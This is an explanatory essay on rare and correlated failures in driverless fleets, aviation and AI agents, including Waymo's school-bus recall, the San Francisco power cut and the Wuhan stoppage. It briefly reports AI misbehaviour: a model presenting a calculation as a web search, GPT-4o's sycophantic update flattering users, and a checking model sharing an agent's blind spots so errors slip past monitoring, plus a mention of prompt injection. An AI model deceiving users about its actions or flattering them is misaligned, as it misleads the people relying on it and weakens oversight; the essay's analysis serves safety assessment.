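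The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports more mixed results from forecasting 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though they did better where the rates changed most. The worst forecast was for using a web browser as a calculator and presenting this to the user as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

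OpenAI says its simulation can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A service that handled a billion messages a day could have 5,000 cases a day of a behaviour at that limit. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. By the rule of three, showing that a failure is rarer than one in a billion would take 3 billion replies without a failure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to estimate such probabilities, and find the prompts responsible, without access to the model's internals.

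Restriction should make all these forecasts more reliable. An agent that only resets passwords receives fewer kinds of input than a general assistant, so its developer has a better chance of testing every important kind. Restriction gives less protection against an attacker, who will look for inputs the test left out.

### The cost of waiting

One side of the dispute over standards holds that a driverless fleet is acceptable once it does less harm than people would do driving the same miles, and that each year of delay causes avoidable harm. Waymo estimates that its fleet has one fewer serious crash every eight days than human drivers would. If that is right, suspending the service for a year would lead to about 45 more serious crashes, as long as people drove the same miles themselves.

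The best-known version of this argument is RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. They modelled 500 possible futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect, in 2040. Consumers then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in every future they examined.

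Very little of the benefit comes from the first cars. Cars that were 10% safer and did 1% of US driving today would prevent about 37 of the 36,640 deaths a year. Cars that were 90% safer and did 80% of the driving would prevent about 26,000. The argument therefore depends on early sales making much safer cars widespread sooner, by getting people to adopt the cars and by giving developers miles to learn from. If developers could learn as quickly from simulation and supervised testing, waiting would lead to fewer extra deaths, though a later start would still delay adoption.

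Kalra accepts that people can't decide when to begin from the numbers alone. A backlash against one crash, even by a fairly safe car, could stop the whole industry and lead to more deaths than a delay would. Kalra suggests a threshold between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro at the time, and said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the research.

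### When one event outweighs all the others

The opposing view is that total or irreversible harm needs its own limit, however well the system performs on average. Aviation regulators, for example, don't loosen their limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, even though flying spares people the greater risk of driving.

Comparing only routine mistakes can miss the harm from rare disasters. In a hypothetical company, human staff make 1,000 mistakes a year that cost $10,000 each, or $10 million in total. AI agents doing the same work make only 200 such mistakes, for $2 million. But each year the agents also have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, which the staff could not cause. That risk adds $100 million to the agents' expected annual cost, bringing it to about ten times that of the staff.

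The company's records would probably show the opposite, because there is a 99% chance of no disaster in ten years, and without one the agents look five times as safe as people. To show from experience alone that the yearly chance of a disaster was below 1 in 1,000, the company would need 3,000 years without one.

Defenders of the comparison can fairly reply that it should include the disaster and then gives the right answer, but that answer depends almost entirely on a probability nobody can measure. If the chance of a disaster is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected harm from the agents falls to $3 million, and the agents are the better choice. Careful assessors could hold either estimate, and a decade of records would hardly help them agree.

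Averaging also treats a loss as something that later gains can offset. A company can make up for a bad year, but no later gains can offset a disaster that destroys it or kills a large number of people. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 of such a disaster adds up to nearly 10% over a century, and a hundred independent deployments with that risk reach the same figure in one year. A risk limit for each deployment is therefore too loose if it ignores how many others there are.

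The separate limit is hard to set without considering what the system is worth, because no useful system has a zero chance of disaster and somebody has to choose how much is acceptable. It is also hard to show that a system meets the limit, because of the same lack of data. The most convincing way to meet it is to make the disaster impossible, or at least impossible for the system to cause.

### Where restriction caps severity

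Physical limits largely cap the damage a single driverless taxi can do, and a human driver in a similar car could do about as much. No single crash can outweigh thousands of others, so comparing crash rates with those of human drivers is a reasonable standard for serious injuries. On present evidence, Waymo's fleet meets that standard on the streets where it operates.

An agent's losses can vary far more. Suppose the smallest loss is $1,000, the largest is $10 billion, and losses ten times as large are ten times as rare. The average loss is then about $17,000, and nearly half of that comes from the one loss in 10,000 that exceeds $10 million. If the deployer limits the agent's access so that no loss can exceed $100,000, the average falls to about $5,600. A few hundred losses are then enough to show the whole range, because one in 100 reaches the cap.

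Such a cap, like a spending limit or a backup the agent can't reach, works when the harm occurs inside systems the deployer controls. Neither helps if the agent publishes confidential records, because nobody can recall them. The dangerous instructions in the tests by Jones and colleagues are even harder to contain, because a model needs no tools to write them and the damage depends on what the reader does next. A narrow list of permissions may make such harm less likely, but it doesn't limit how severe the harm can be.

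A fleet's maximum loss is the cap on each agent's losses multiplied by the number of agents. If a million agents can each lose at most $500, and 2% of them lose the full $500 in a year, the total is about $10 million. If the failures were independent, the total would rarely differ from that by more than 2%, so a company could budget for it. But if one flaw caused every agent to overspend in the same week, the same cap would allow a loss of $500 million.

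## When one fault affects many units at once

A common-cause failure occurs when several units fail together because they share a fault or are exposed to the same event, such as when one flaw makes every agent in a fleet overspend in the same week. Common causes can make large simultaneous failures far more likely without changing the fleet's average failure rate.

### How a shared cause changes the odds

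Suppose each of 3,871 driverless cars has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a certain error on a given night. The fleet averages 0.039 errors a night, or one about every 26 nights. If the errors are independent, the chance of exactly seven in one night is

e^(−0.0387) × 0.0387⁷ / 7! ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴

or 2.5 in 100 trillion. The fleet would wait about 100 billion years for such a night. Yet on one night in May 2026, seven Waymo cars made the same error in freeway construction zones, part of a problem that led to a recall of nearly 4,000 cars, as Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports. A higher error rate alone is a poor explanation. It would have to be about 1 in 550 per car, and then the fleet would make several such errors almost every night.

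Now suppose that 1% of each car's risk comes from a shared fault that affects the whole fleet on the same night, and the other 99% is independent. Each car's chance of an error is still 1 in 100,000, and the fleet still averages 0.039 errors a night. But the chance of at least seven errors in one night is now about 1 in 10 million, roughly four million times as high as when all the risk is independent.

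A weaker link between failures also matters in a large fleet. If *n* cars each fail with probability *p*, and any two cars' failures have correlation ρ, the variance of the number of failures is

*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

If 1,000 cars each have a 1% chance of getting stuck in a given month, ten get stuck on average. The standard deviation is about 3 if the failures are independent, but about 22 if the correlation between any two cars' failures is just 0.05. A company with enough tow trucks for 20 cars would rarely run short in the first case, but could run badly short in the second.

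The harm from each failure can depend on how many others happen at the same time. One stuck taxi blocks a lane until somebody moves it. If a hundred taxis get stuck at once, they need the same tow trucks and may block each other's detours, so they can do much more harm than a hundred that get stuck on different days.

Shared causes also make mileage weaker evidence of safety. If a fleet has driven 100 million miles but been through only one citywide power cut, that provides one observation of how it handles power cuts, however many cars were involved. Restricting the fleet to one city can increase the risk of many cars failing at once, because they all depend on the same power grid and meet the same storms.

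### The software release that affected school buses

Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. This feature had been in the software for some time before it caused the problem with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, traces the problem to a software release of August 20, 2025, that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September.

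After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It would then drive on to get out of the way while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The defect came from an interaction between the old feature and the new predictions, so testing each separately could easily have missed it.

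In the first known case, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found this case through its own monitoring. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the cause. On October 30, a safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of schedule, and Waymo installed the fix in stages between November 5 and 17. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. It linked 12 traffic citations to the defect and reported no collisions.

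The last car received the fix eight weeks after the first known case. NHTSA says the fleet was driving two million miles a week at the time, so it drove about 16 million miles in those eight weeks.

The defect did not require any change in the permitted conditions, since the cars could meet school buses on the same kinds of street before and after the August release. But most of Waymo's evidence came from miles driven on earlier software, and those miles could not show how the August release would behave at a school bus.

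The old record still had some value, because much of the software presumably stayed the same. How much of the record still applies after an update depends on which behaviours the update can affect, and engineers may not know this in advance. A permit that lists streets, speeds and weather but doesn't cover software changes therefore omits something that can suddenly change the failure rate.

### Violations after the fix

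Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of these cars may not have had the fix yet, since the rollout lasted until November 17. The district had documented 19 violations in all. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes one where a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's public schools recorded another six.

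The district asked Waymo to stop driving while students were commonly being picked up and dropped off. Tanya Topka, who directed NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo had done so or planned to. Waymo declined to suspend service around schools and said its software update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. The district's proposal would have narrowed the conditions in which the cars could drive, so it would have worked even if the update did not. It would also have stopped the service for part of each school day, and some of the lost trips would have gone to human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally.

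NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident with a different cause, in Austin on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading students. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

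The car had stopped correctly, but it started moving again because a human remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. The recall describes a software fix that keeps cars from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting for a bus, which wouldn't necessarily have prevented this. The fleet shares the same remote assistance, so unclear camera images or poor training could lead to the same wrong answer for many cars.

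In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. This is good evidence that the problem continued, but the fix may still have made incidents less frequent. For example, if 40 incidents occurred in the eight weeks before the fix was complete and 60 in the 24 weeks afterwards, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had halved. The total number of incidents is confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the actual change in rate.

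Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. This suggests improvement, but school buses run much less in the summer, and a car can pass a bus without being cited, as in the first known case. Austin's cameras may also have made violations easier to detect there than elsewhere. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms.

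### The San Francisco power cut

An outside event can also make a whole fleet fail at once. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also asks remote assistance to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

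Waymo (2026) described the failure in a filing to California's public utilities regulator. 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 PM their requests to remote assistants rose well above normal. The assistants took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM.

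A simple queue shows how a moderate rise in requests can have this effect. Suppose 40 remote assistants can each answer 60 requests an hour, 2,400 in total. They can keep up with 2,000 requests an hour, but at 3,000 the backlog grows by 600 every hour. After 55 minutes, 550 cars are waiting and the newest faces a delay of about 14 minutes. The waiting cars also block other vehicles, which could lead to more requests. Waymo declined to tell city officials how many remote operators it had for each car, so outsiders can't calculate how close its real system was to this limit.

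Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area during the power cut. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and some of the stops were unrelated to dark traffic signals. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to count stops, not cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, or about 4% of the stops, which matches Waymo's percentage.

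At least three of the cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call.

Waymo had anticipated dark traffic signals, and its cars could usually handle each one. The problem came from having cars send requests to humans, a precaution from the service's early days, when there were fewer cars. One car waiting for an answer causes little trouble, but requests from a whole fleet can overwhelm the people who answer them. A company could therefore test each car thoroughly at a dark intersection and still miss the problem.

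Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in these requests. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. This lowers the risk of a mass stoppage, but the cars will presumably cross more dark intersections without human confirmation, which may slightly raise the risk at each one.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of March 31, 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in Wuhan, China. AP (2026) reports that police blamed a "system malfunction" and knew of no injuries. Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out.

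Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system had probably caused the outage. Zhu also argued in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) that the cars should have been able to pull over. One passenger's 20-minute trip took nearly two hours, and videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

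A Chinese commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), similarly says that losing the connection triggered each car's fallback, which was to stop where it was. If that is right, a fallback meant to protect one car put a hundred cars in danger at once. This isn't an official finding. By September, Baidu still had not published the cause or the details of its repairs, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

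Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day. When the cars returned in August, they served only some outer districts and avoided the busy centre. Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026) reports that the Chinese government meanwhile stopped issuing new permits for the whole industry. Cities resumed issuing permits only after a national safety review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

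In August, China also released a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, which takes effect in July 2027 (Chi, 2026, *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*). According to the Chinese commentary, the June draft required a car to respond sensibly on its own when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. Such a rule would make cars less dependent on one central system, but a single fault could still affect many of them because the same software would take over in each car.

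### AI agents that share a model

Many companies can build agents on the same AI model, so one model's weaknesses can appear in many products. Even if the agents have different tools and instructions, a message that tricks one may well trick others. If a company runs 10,000 agents on one model, their failures are therefore not independent.

Using models from different developers helps less than it might seem to. Knight and Leveson (1986) found a similar problem with ordinary software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, they tested 27 versions of a program that students had written separately. Different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

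AI models show a related pattern. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These question-answering tests don't measure how often working agents fail together, but they do count against assuming that agents fail independently.

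Correlation matters most when one model checks another's work. Suppose an agent makes a harmful error in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and a second model misses 5% of errors. If the misses are unrelated to the kind of error, 1 task in 20,000 ends with an undetected error. But if the second model misses half of the errors because it has the same blind spots as the agent, and misses 5% of the rest, about 1 task in 1,900 does. The check then roughly halves the number of errors that get through, instead of reducing it by a factor of 20.

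In April 2025, a single update to OpenAI's GPT-4o affected many users at once, although this case involved a chatbot and not an agent. The update made the model too agreeable, including by validating users' doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that automated tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. The trial measured whether people liked the model, which was a poor way to detect flattery.

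### Pausing and repairing a whole fleet

A shared system is easier to correct than a city's human drivers. A ticket for passing a school bus may change one driver's behaviour, while a software update can change thousands of cars within days. The operator can also stop all the cars, which no authority can easily do with human drivers. The four cases above show how quickly companies used these measures.

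| Case | First sign of trouble | Fleet-wide response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | First known incident on September 22, 2025 | Fix in every car by November 17 | 8 weeks |
| San Francisco | Surge in requests at about 5 PM | Service suspended at about 5:55 PM | 55 minutes |
| Wuhan | Reports of stopped cars at about 9 PM | Service suspended the next day | Less than a day |
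| GPT-4o | Update complete on April 25, 2025 | Return to the old version, begun on April 28 | 3 days |

Only the San Francisco response took less than an hour, and it came after cars had begun blocking streets. Suspending a taxi service stops new trips, but the cars already on the road still have to park or return to a depot, which is hardest when traffic is already jammed or the cars have lost their connection.

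A pause works better when the cars can keep driving safely somewhere else. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving after the construction-zone incidents while it worked on a software fix. That protected the whole fleet from one known danger without stranding the cars. But the operator has to know which conditions to exclude and be willing to give up trips in those conditions.

Repairs are less certain to work than pauses. Waymo took 13 days to install the school-bus fix once the rollout began, but violations continued long after that. Installing a fix everywhere at once would be quicker, but any mistake in it would also affect every car.

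### What a staged release can catch

Companies can limit that danger with a staged release, in which a small part of the fleet runs new software before the rest. The August release reached most of Waymo's cars about four weeks after its date, which suggests that a smaller group had it first. If so, using it in that group didn't reveal the school-bus defect in time, since the first known incident came after the broad deployment.

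The defect may have been too rare for a small trial to catch. Waymo's cars received the 12 citations in about seven weeks, or roughly 1.7 a week across the fleet. If 5% of the cars had run the new software for four weeks, there would have been only a 29% chance that any of them received a citation. Reaching a 95% chance would have taken about 36 weeks. Waymo's own monitoring can detect incidents that police miss, so its chances of catching the defect were better than these figures suggest, but a short trial with few cars is still a weak test for rare errors.

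Staging helps more once somebody has noticed the problem. At 1.7 citations a week, a defect that takes eight weeks to fix produces about 13 citations if the whole fleet has it, but fewer than one if only 5% does. A small first stage limits the damage, but a larger one would reveal the defect sooner. A company can partly avoid this trade-off by sending the first cars where the changed behaviour matters most. For a change that affects how cars give way to buses, that would mean supervised drives along school-bus routes.

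A staged release gives little protection against a power cut or a lost connection, because cars with old and new software depend on the same signals, network and remote staff. The operator has to test that shared support separately, for example by sending remote assistants many simulated requests at once, or by cutting the connection to a group of test cars on a closed road.

Another option is to keep two different versions of the software in service permanently, so that a defect in one can't stop the whole fleet. But this leaves weaker evidence about each version. If each drives half the miles without a serious failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate twice as high as for a single version that had driven them all. The protection is also incomplete, because two versions can still fail on the same difficult input, as some of the students' 27 programs did.

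## Why permitted conditions widen after early success

Premise 4 is that the permitted conditions widen only when evidence supports it. Widening can mean a new city, a higher speed, a new vehicle, or fewer human approvals. It counts against the premise if the company relied on the new conditions before it had evidence about them. Growth alone doesn't, because most companies that start small intend to expand.

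### Signs that widening has outrun the evidence

A shop might let an agent approve refunds of up to $50, then raise the limit to $5,000 after 2,000 refunds without a complaint. That record includes no refunds above $50 and no attempts by fraudsters who would try for $5,000 but not for $50. The shop could first have the agent recommend decisions on a few hundred large refunds while an employee makes the final decision.

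Outsiders rarely see a company's internal reasoning, but they can often check for signs like these:

| | Widening that follows evidence | Widening that outruns it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The company sets the pass mark before the test | It sets or moves the mark after seeing the result |
| Source of evidence | The new conditions, or tests that imitate them | Only the old conditions |
| Timing | The date depends on the result | The date comes first |
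| Safety assessment | Someone redoes it for the new version | The old one stays in the file |
| After bad news | Conditions sometimes narrow again | Conditions only widen |

These signs can mislead one at a time. A company might announce a launch date early because its tests have already gone well.

### Mercedes-Benz and the low-speed motorway system

Narrow conditions make a product safer but less useful, and customers may not pay for it. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the first Level 3 system on sale in the United States. It let the driver stop watching the road, but only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, and at up to 40 mph, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Customers bought the hardware and then paid $2,500 a year for the service. A driver who spent 100 hours a year in traffic that met every condition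 would have paid $25 an hour for it.

Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the 2026 S-Class. It told WardsAuto that it had reassessed both the value to customers and the US rules, which require it to certify a Level 3 system state by state. S&P Global (2026) reports that BMW is also dropping its Level 3 system from the 7 Series and that Stellantis shelved one in 2025. It concludes that these systems worked technically but could not sustain a business. It does not cite safety failures as a reason.

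The replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, is due to work across the United States, including in heavy city traffic, but the driver has to supervise it. Mercedes-Benz gave up autonomy to widen the conditions in which the system can operate. This was more attractive because the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system drives, whereas the driver is liable at Level 2. Mercedes-Benz is also developing a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph, twice the old limit.

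This case shows commercial pressure to widen the permitted conditions, but not reckless widening, because Mercedes-Benz withdrew the narrow product instead. Some narrow products last, such as airport shuttles, whose customers need only one track. But a regulator who approves a system that covers only part of what customers want should expect the company either to ask for wider conditions or to leave the market.

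### Waymo's expansion from 2025 to late 2026

Investors reward growth as well. In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, and its *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) promises "unprecedented velocity" and unchanged safety standards. The company was then preparing to launch in more than 20 additional cities. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) had already set a target of a million rides a week by the end of 2026, up from a million a month in spring 2025.

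Waymo served five metropolitan areas in November 2025 and 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Its weekly mileage rose from about two million in autumn 2025 to more than four million by June 2026 (Waymo, 2026). Existing areas grew too, with Austin's going from 40 to 130 square miles in about a year (Axios, *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like*, 2026). In late October, Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles across five metropolitan areas.

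California's permits show how much the conditions have widened. Waymo's first permit for driverless testing there covered parts of five towns around its headquarters, at speeds up to 65 mph and in weather no worse than fog and light rain, according to Waymo (2018). By August 2026, Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) listed all road types, speed limits and hours of the day, and all rain and fog. The only weather it excluded was widespread snow or ice on the road.

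Waymo needs two approvals to expand its paid service in California. The DMV decides whether the cars are safe on the road, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) reviews the plan for protecting passengers. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates, and CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* describes the latest permitted area.

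| DMV approval | Area added | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2024 | Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | March 1, 2024 |
| March 17, 2025 | More of the Peninsula, including San José | May 19, 2025 |
| November 21, 2025 | The rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and nearly all of Southern California | August 14, 2026 |

The DMV approved the largest of these expansions four days after Waymo finished installing its first fix for the school-bus defect, before anyone could know whether the fix worked. The San Francisco power cut, the San Antonio flood and the trouble in freeway construction zones all happened before the second approval. San Diego's transit agency cited the power cut in a protest to the CPUC, warning that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. CPUC staff replied that the DMV was responsible for road safety and that their review covered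 only the passenger safety plan, but they asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions and accepted its answer.

Waymo's crash record gives it a much better case for expansion than most companies have. In Atlanta, which it added to its safety analysis in June 2026, its cars had 94% fewer airbag-deployment crashes than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles. They also had no serious-injury crashes, compared with about 1.2 expected for human drivers. That is weak evidence, because a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 30% chance of having none. Waymo began service in Atlanta before any of these figures were available.

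Recent state data also shows improvement, though probably mostly in Waymo's old territory. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's collisions in California fell from 291 in the second quarter of 2026 to 201 in the third, while its mileage rose 18%. The rate of 6.0 collisions per million miles was the lowest in seven quarters. Over the same period, the area on which Waymo reports grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298. But Hubbard points out that the filing doesn't show where rides took place, and Waymo had said that it would enter the new area gradually.

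It is unclear how much rivalry contributed. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) lists 30 companies with permits to test with a safety driver, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) describes several well-funded companies competing for the market. But InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* describes Zoox and Tesla as expanding more slowly than Waymo, so Waymo had little reason to fear that either would soon overtake it.

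Waymo also accepted some commercial losses for safety. When it paused freeway driving, its California rides fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% below June, and Hubbard thinks the pause may explain the dip. The evidence on Waymo's expansion is therefore mixed. Its general crash record supports expansion, and it has narrowed its permitted conditions after bad news, but it also set growth targets in advance and encountered some rare dangers only once its cars were in service.

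### Users who approve less and interrupt more

Users of AI agents can widen the permitted conditions themselves by changing a setting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how often they do so, using millions of interactions from two sources. One source was Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The other was the service other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's models, from which the researchers sampled 998,481 single actions that they could not link into sessions. Privacy limits kept the researchers from inspecting the data, so they used Anthropic's model Claude to classify it.

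Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

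That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The comparison also covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was an unusually heavy user. Such people may have trusted the agent more from the start.

The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns also rose, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that users were also building trust and attempting more ambitious work. The longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

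A user's own experience is evidence of an agent's safety, but it can't rule out rare disasters. By the rule of three, a user who has had 750 sessions without a serious loss can conclude only that such losses occur in fewer than about one session in 250. If one session in 1,000 destroyed important data, nearly half of the users with 750 sessions would never have seen a loss. They would have good reason to trust the agent with everyday work, but little reason to let it handle their only copy of something.

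Most of the agents' actions were low-risk. Only 0.8% of the sampled actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a job of 100 actions would average 0.8 irreversible ones, so the share of jobs with at least one could be much higher than 0.8%. 80% of actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved, though Claude tended to overestimate human involvement. That involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, so people were least involved where mistakes are probably hardest to spot.

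In a follow-up, Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, running to April 2026, mainly to learn whether people without coding experience can direct an agent through complex work. It also reports that users now average 20 hours a week with the tool, so the agent is being used more as well as being given more freedom.

### Warnings that come to look normal

Conditions can also widen without anyone changing a rule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had first found gas damage to an O-ring in 1981, after the shuttle program's second flight.

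Vaughan found that NASA and its contractor investigated the damage, found an explanation, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. Their judgement then became the standard for the next flight, so slightly worse damage looked like a small departure from normal. Over several years, they moved in this way from a design that allowed no damage to one in which they expected it. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

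Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, objected to using earlier space shuttle flights as evidence of safety. Some shuttles had returned safely with damage the design did not anticipate, and Feynman counted each case as a warning. On one flight, gas had eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius. NASA claimed a safety factor of three because a ring failed in tests only after a cut one radius deep. Feynman replied that the design called for no erosion at all, so there was no safety factor. The flight record was also too short to be strong evidence. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a disaster is consistent with a failure rate as high as one in eight.

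Other writers have since applied the idea to computing. Schneier's *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* describes how security staff can become so used to breaking their own rules that only outsiders notice. Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) discusses an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. Willison worries that companies will keep running vulnerable agents because no such attack has yet caused a loss big enough to make headlines.

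The idea is easy to overuse, because almost any relaxed rule looks like deviance after an accident, and nobody studies the relaxed rules that did no harm. It is fairer to compare current practice with the original standard than with last year's. If Anthropic is willing to give Claude access that the company would have rejected a year earlier, that could be drift, or it could be a reasonable response to better models and safeguards. To tell which, an outsider would need to see the original reasons for rejecting that access and the evidence that those reasons no longer applied.

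### Two cases from aviation

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a safety assessment can become outdated as the design changes. Its flight-control software included a function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It acted only if the main wing met the air at a steep angle and the aircraft was under a high g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

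In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall. It removed the g-force condition and raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. A single faulty angle sensor could now trigger MCAS soon after take-off.

Boeing did not send the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certification documents that described the change. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the FAA's test pilots knew about the change but key certification engineers did not. Boeing had used a simulator to assess the danger of an unwanted MCAS activation, but it did not simulate a faulty sensor together with the confusing cockpit alerts it would set off. Faulty sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

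The FAA more carefully relaxed ETOPS, the rules on how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport. From 1953, the United States generally kept such aircraft within 60 minutes of a place to land, in case an engine failed. The FAA allowed 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, and set requirements for longer distances in 2007. At each step it required a lower rate of engine shutdowns in flight.

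If each engine shuts down *r* times per hour, and reaching an airport on the other engine takes *T* hours, the chance per flight hour of losing one engine and then the other on the way is roughly

2*r* × *rT* = 2*r*²*T*

The table applies this formula to the shutdown limits, assuming independent failures and the longest permitted diversion.

| Longest diversion | Shutdown limit per 1,000 engine hours | Chance per flight hour of losing both engines |
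|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 100 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 420 million |
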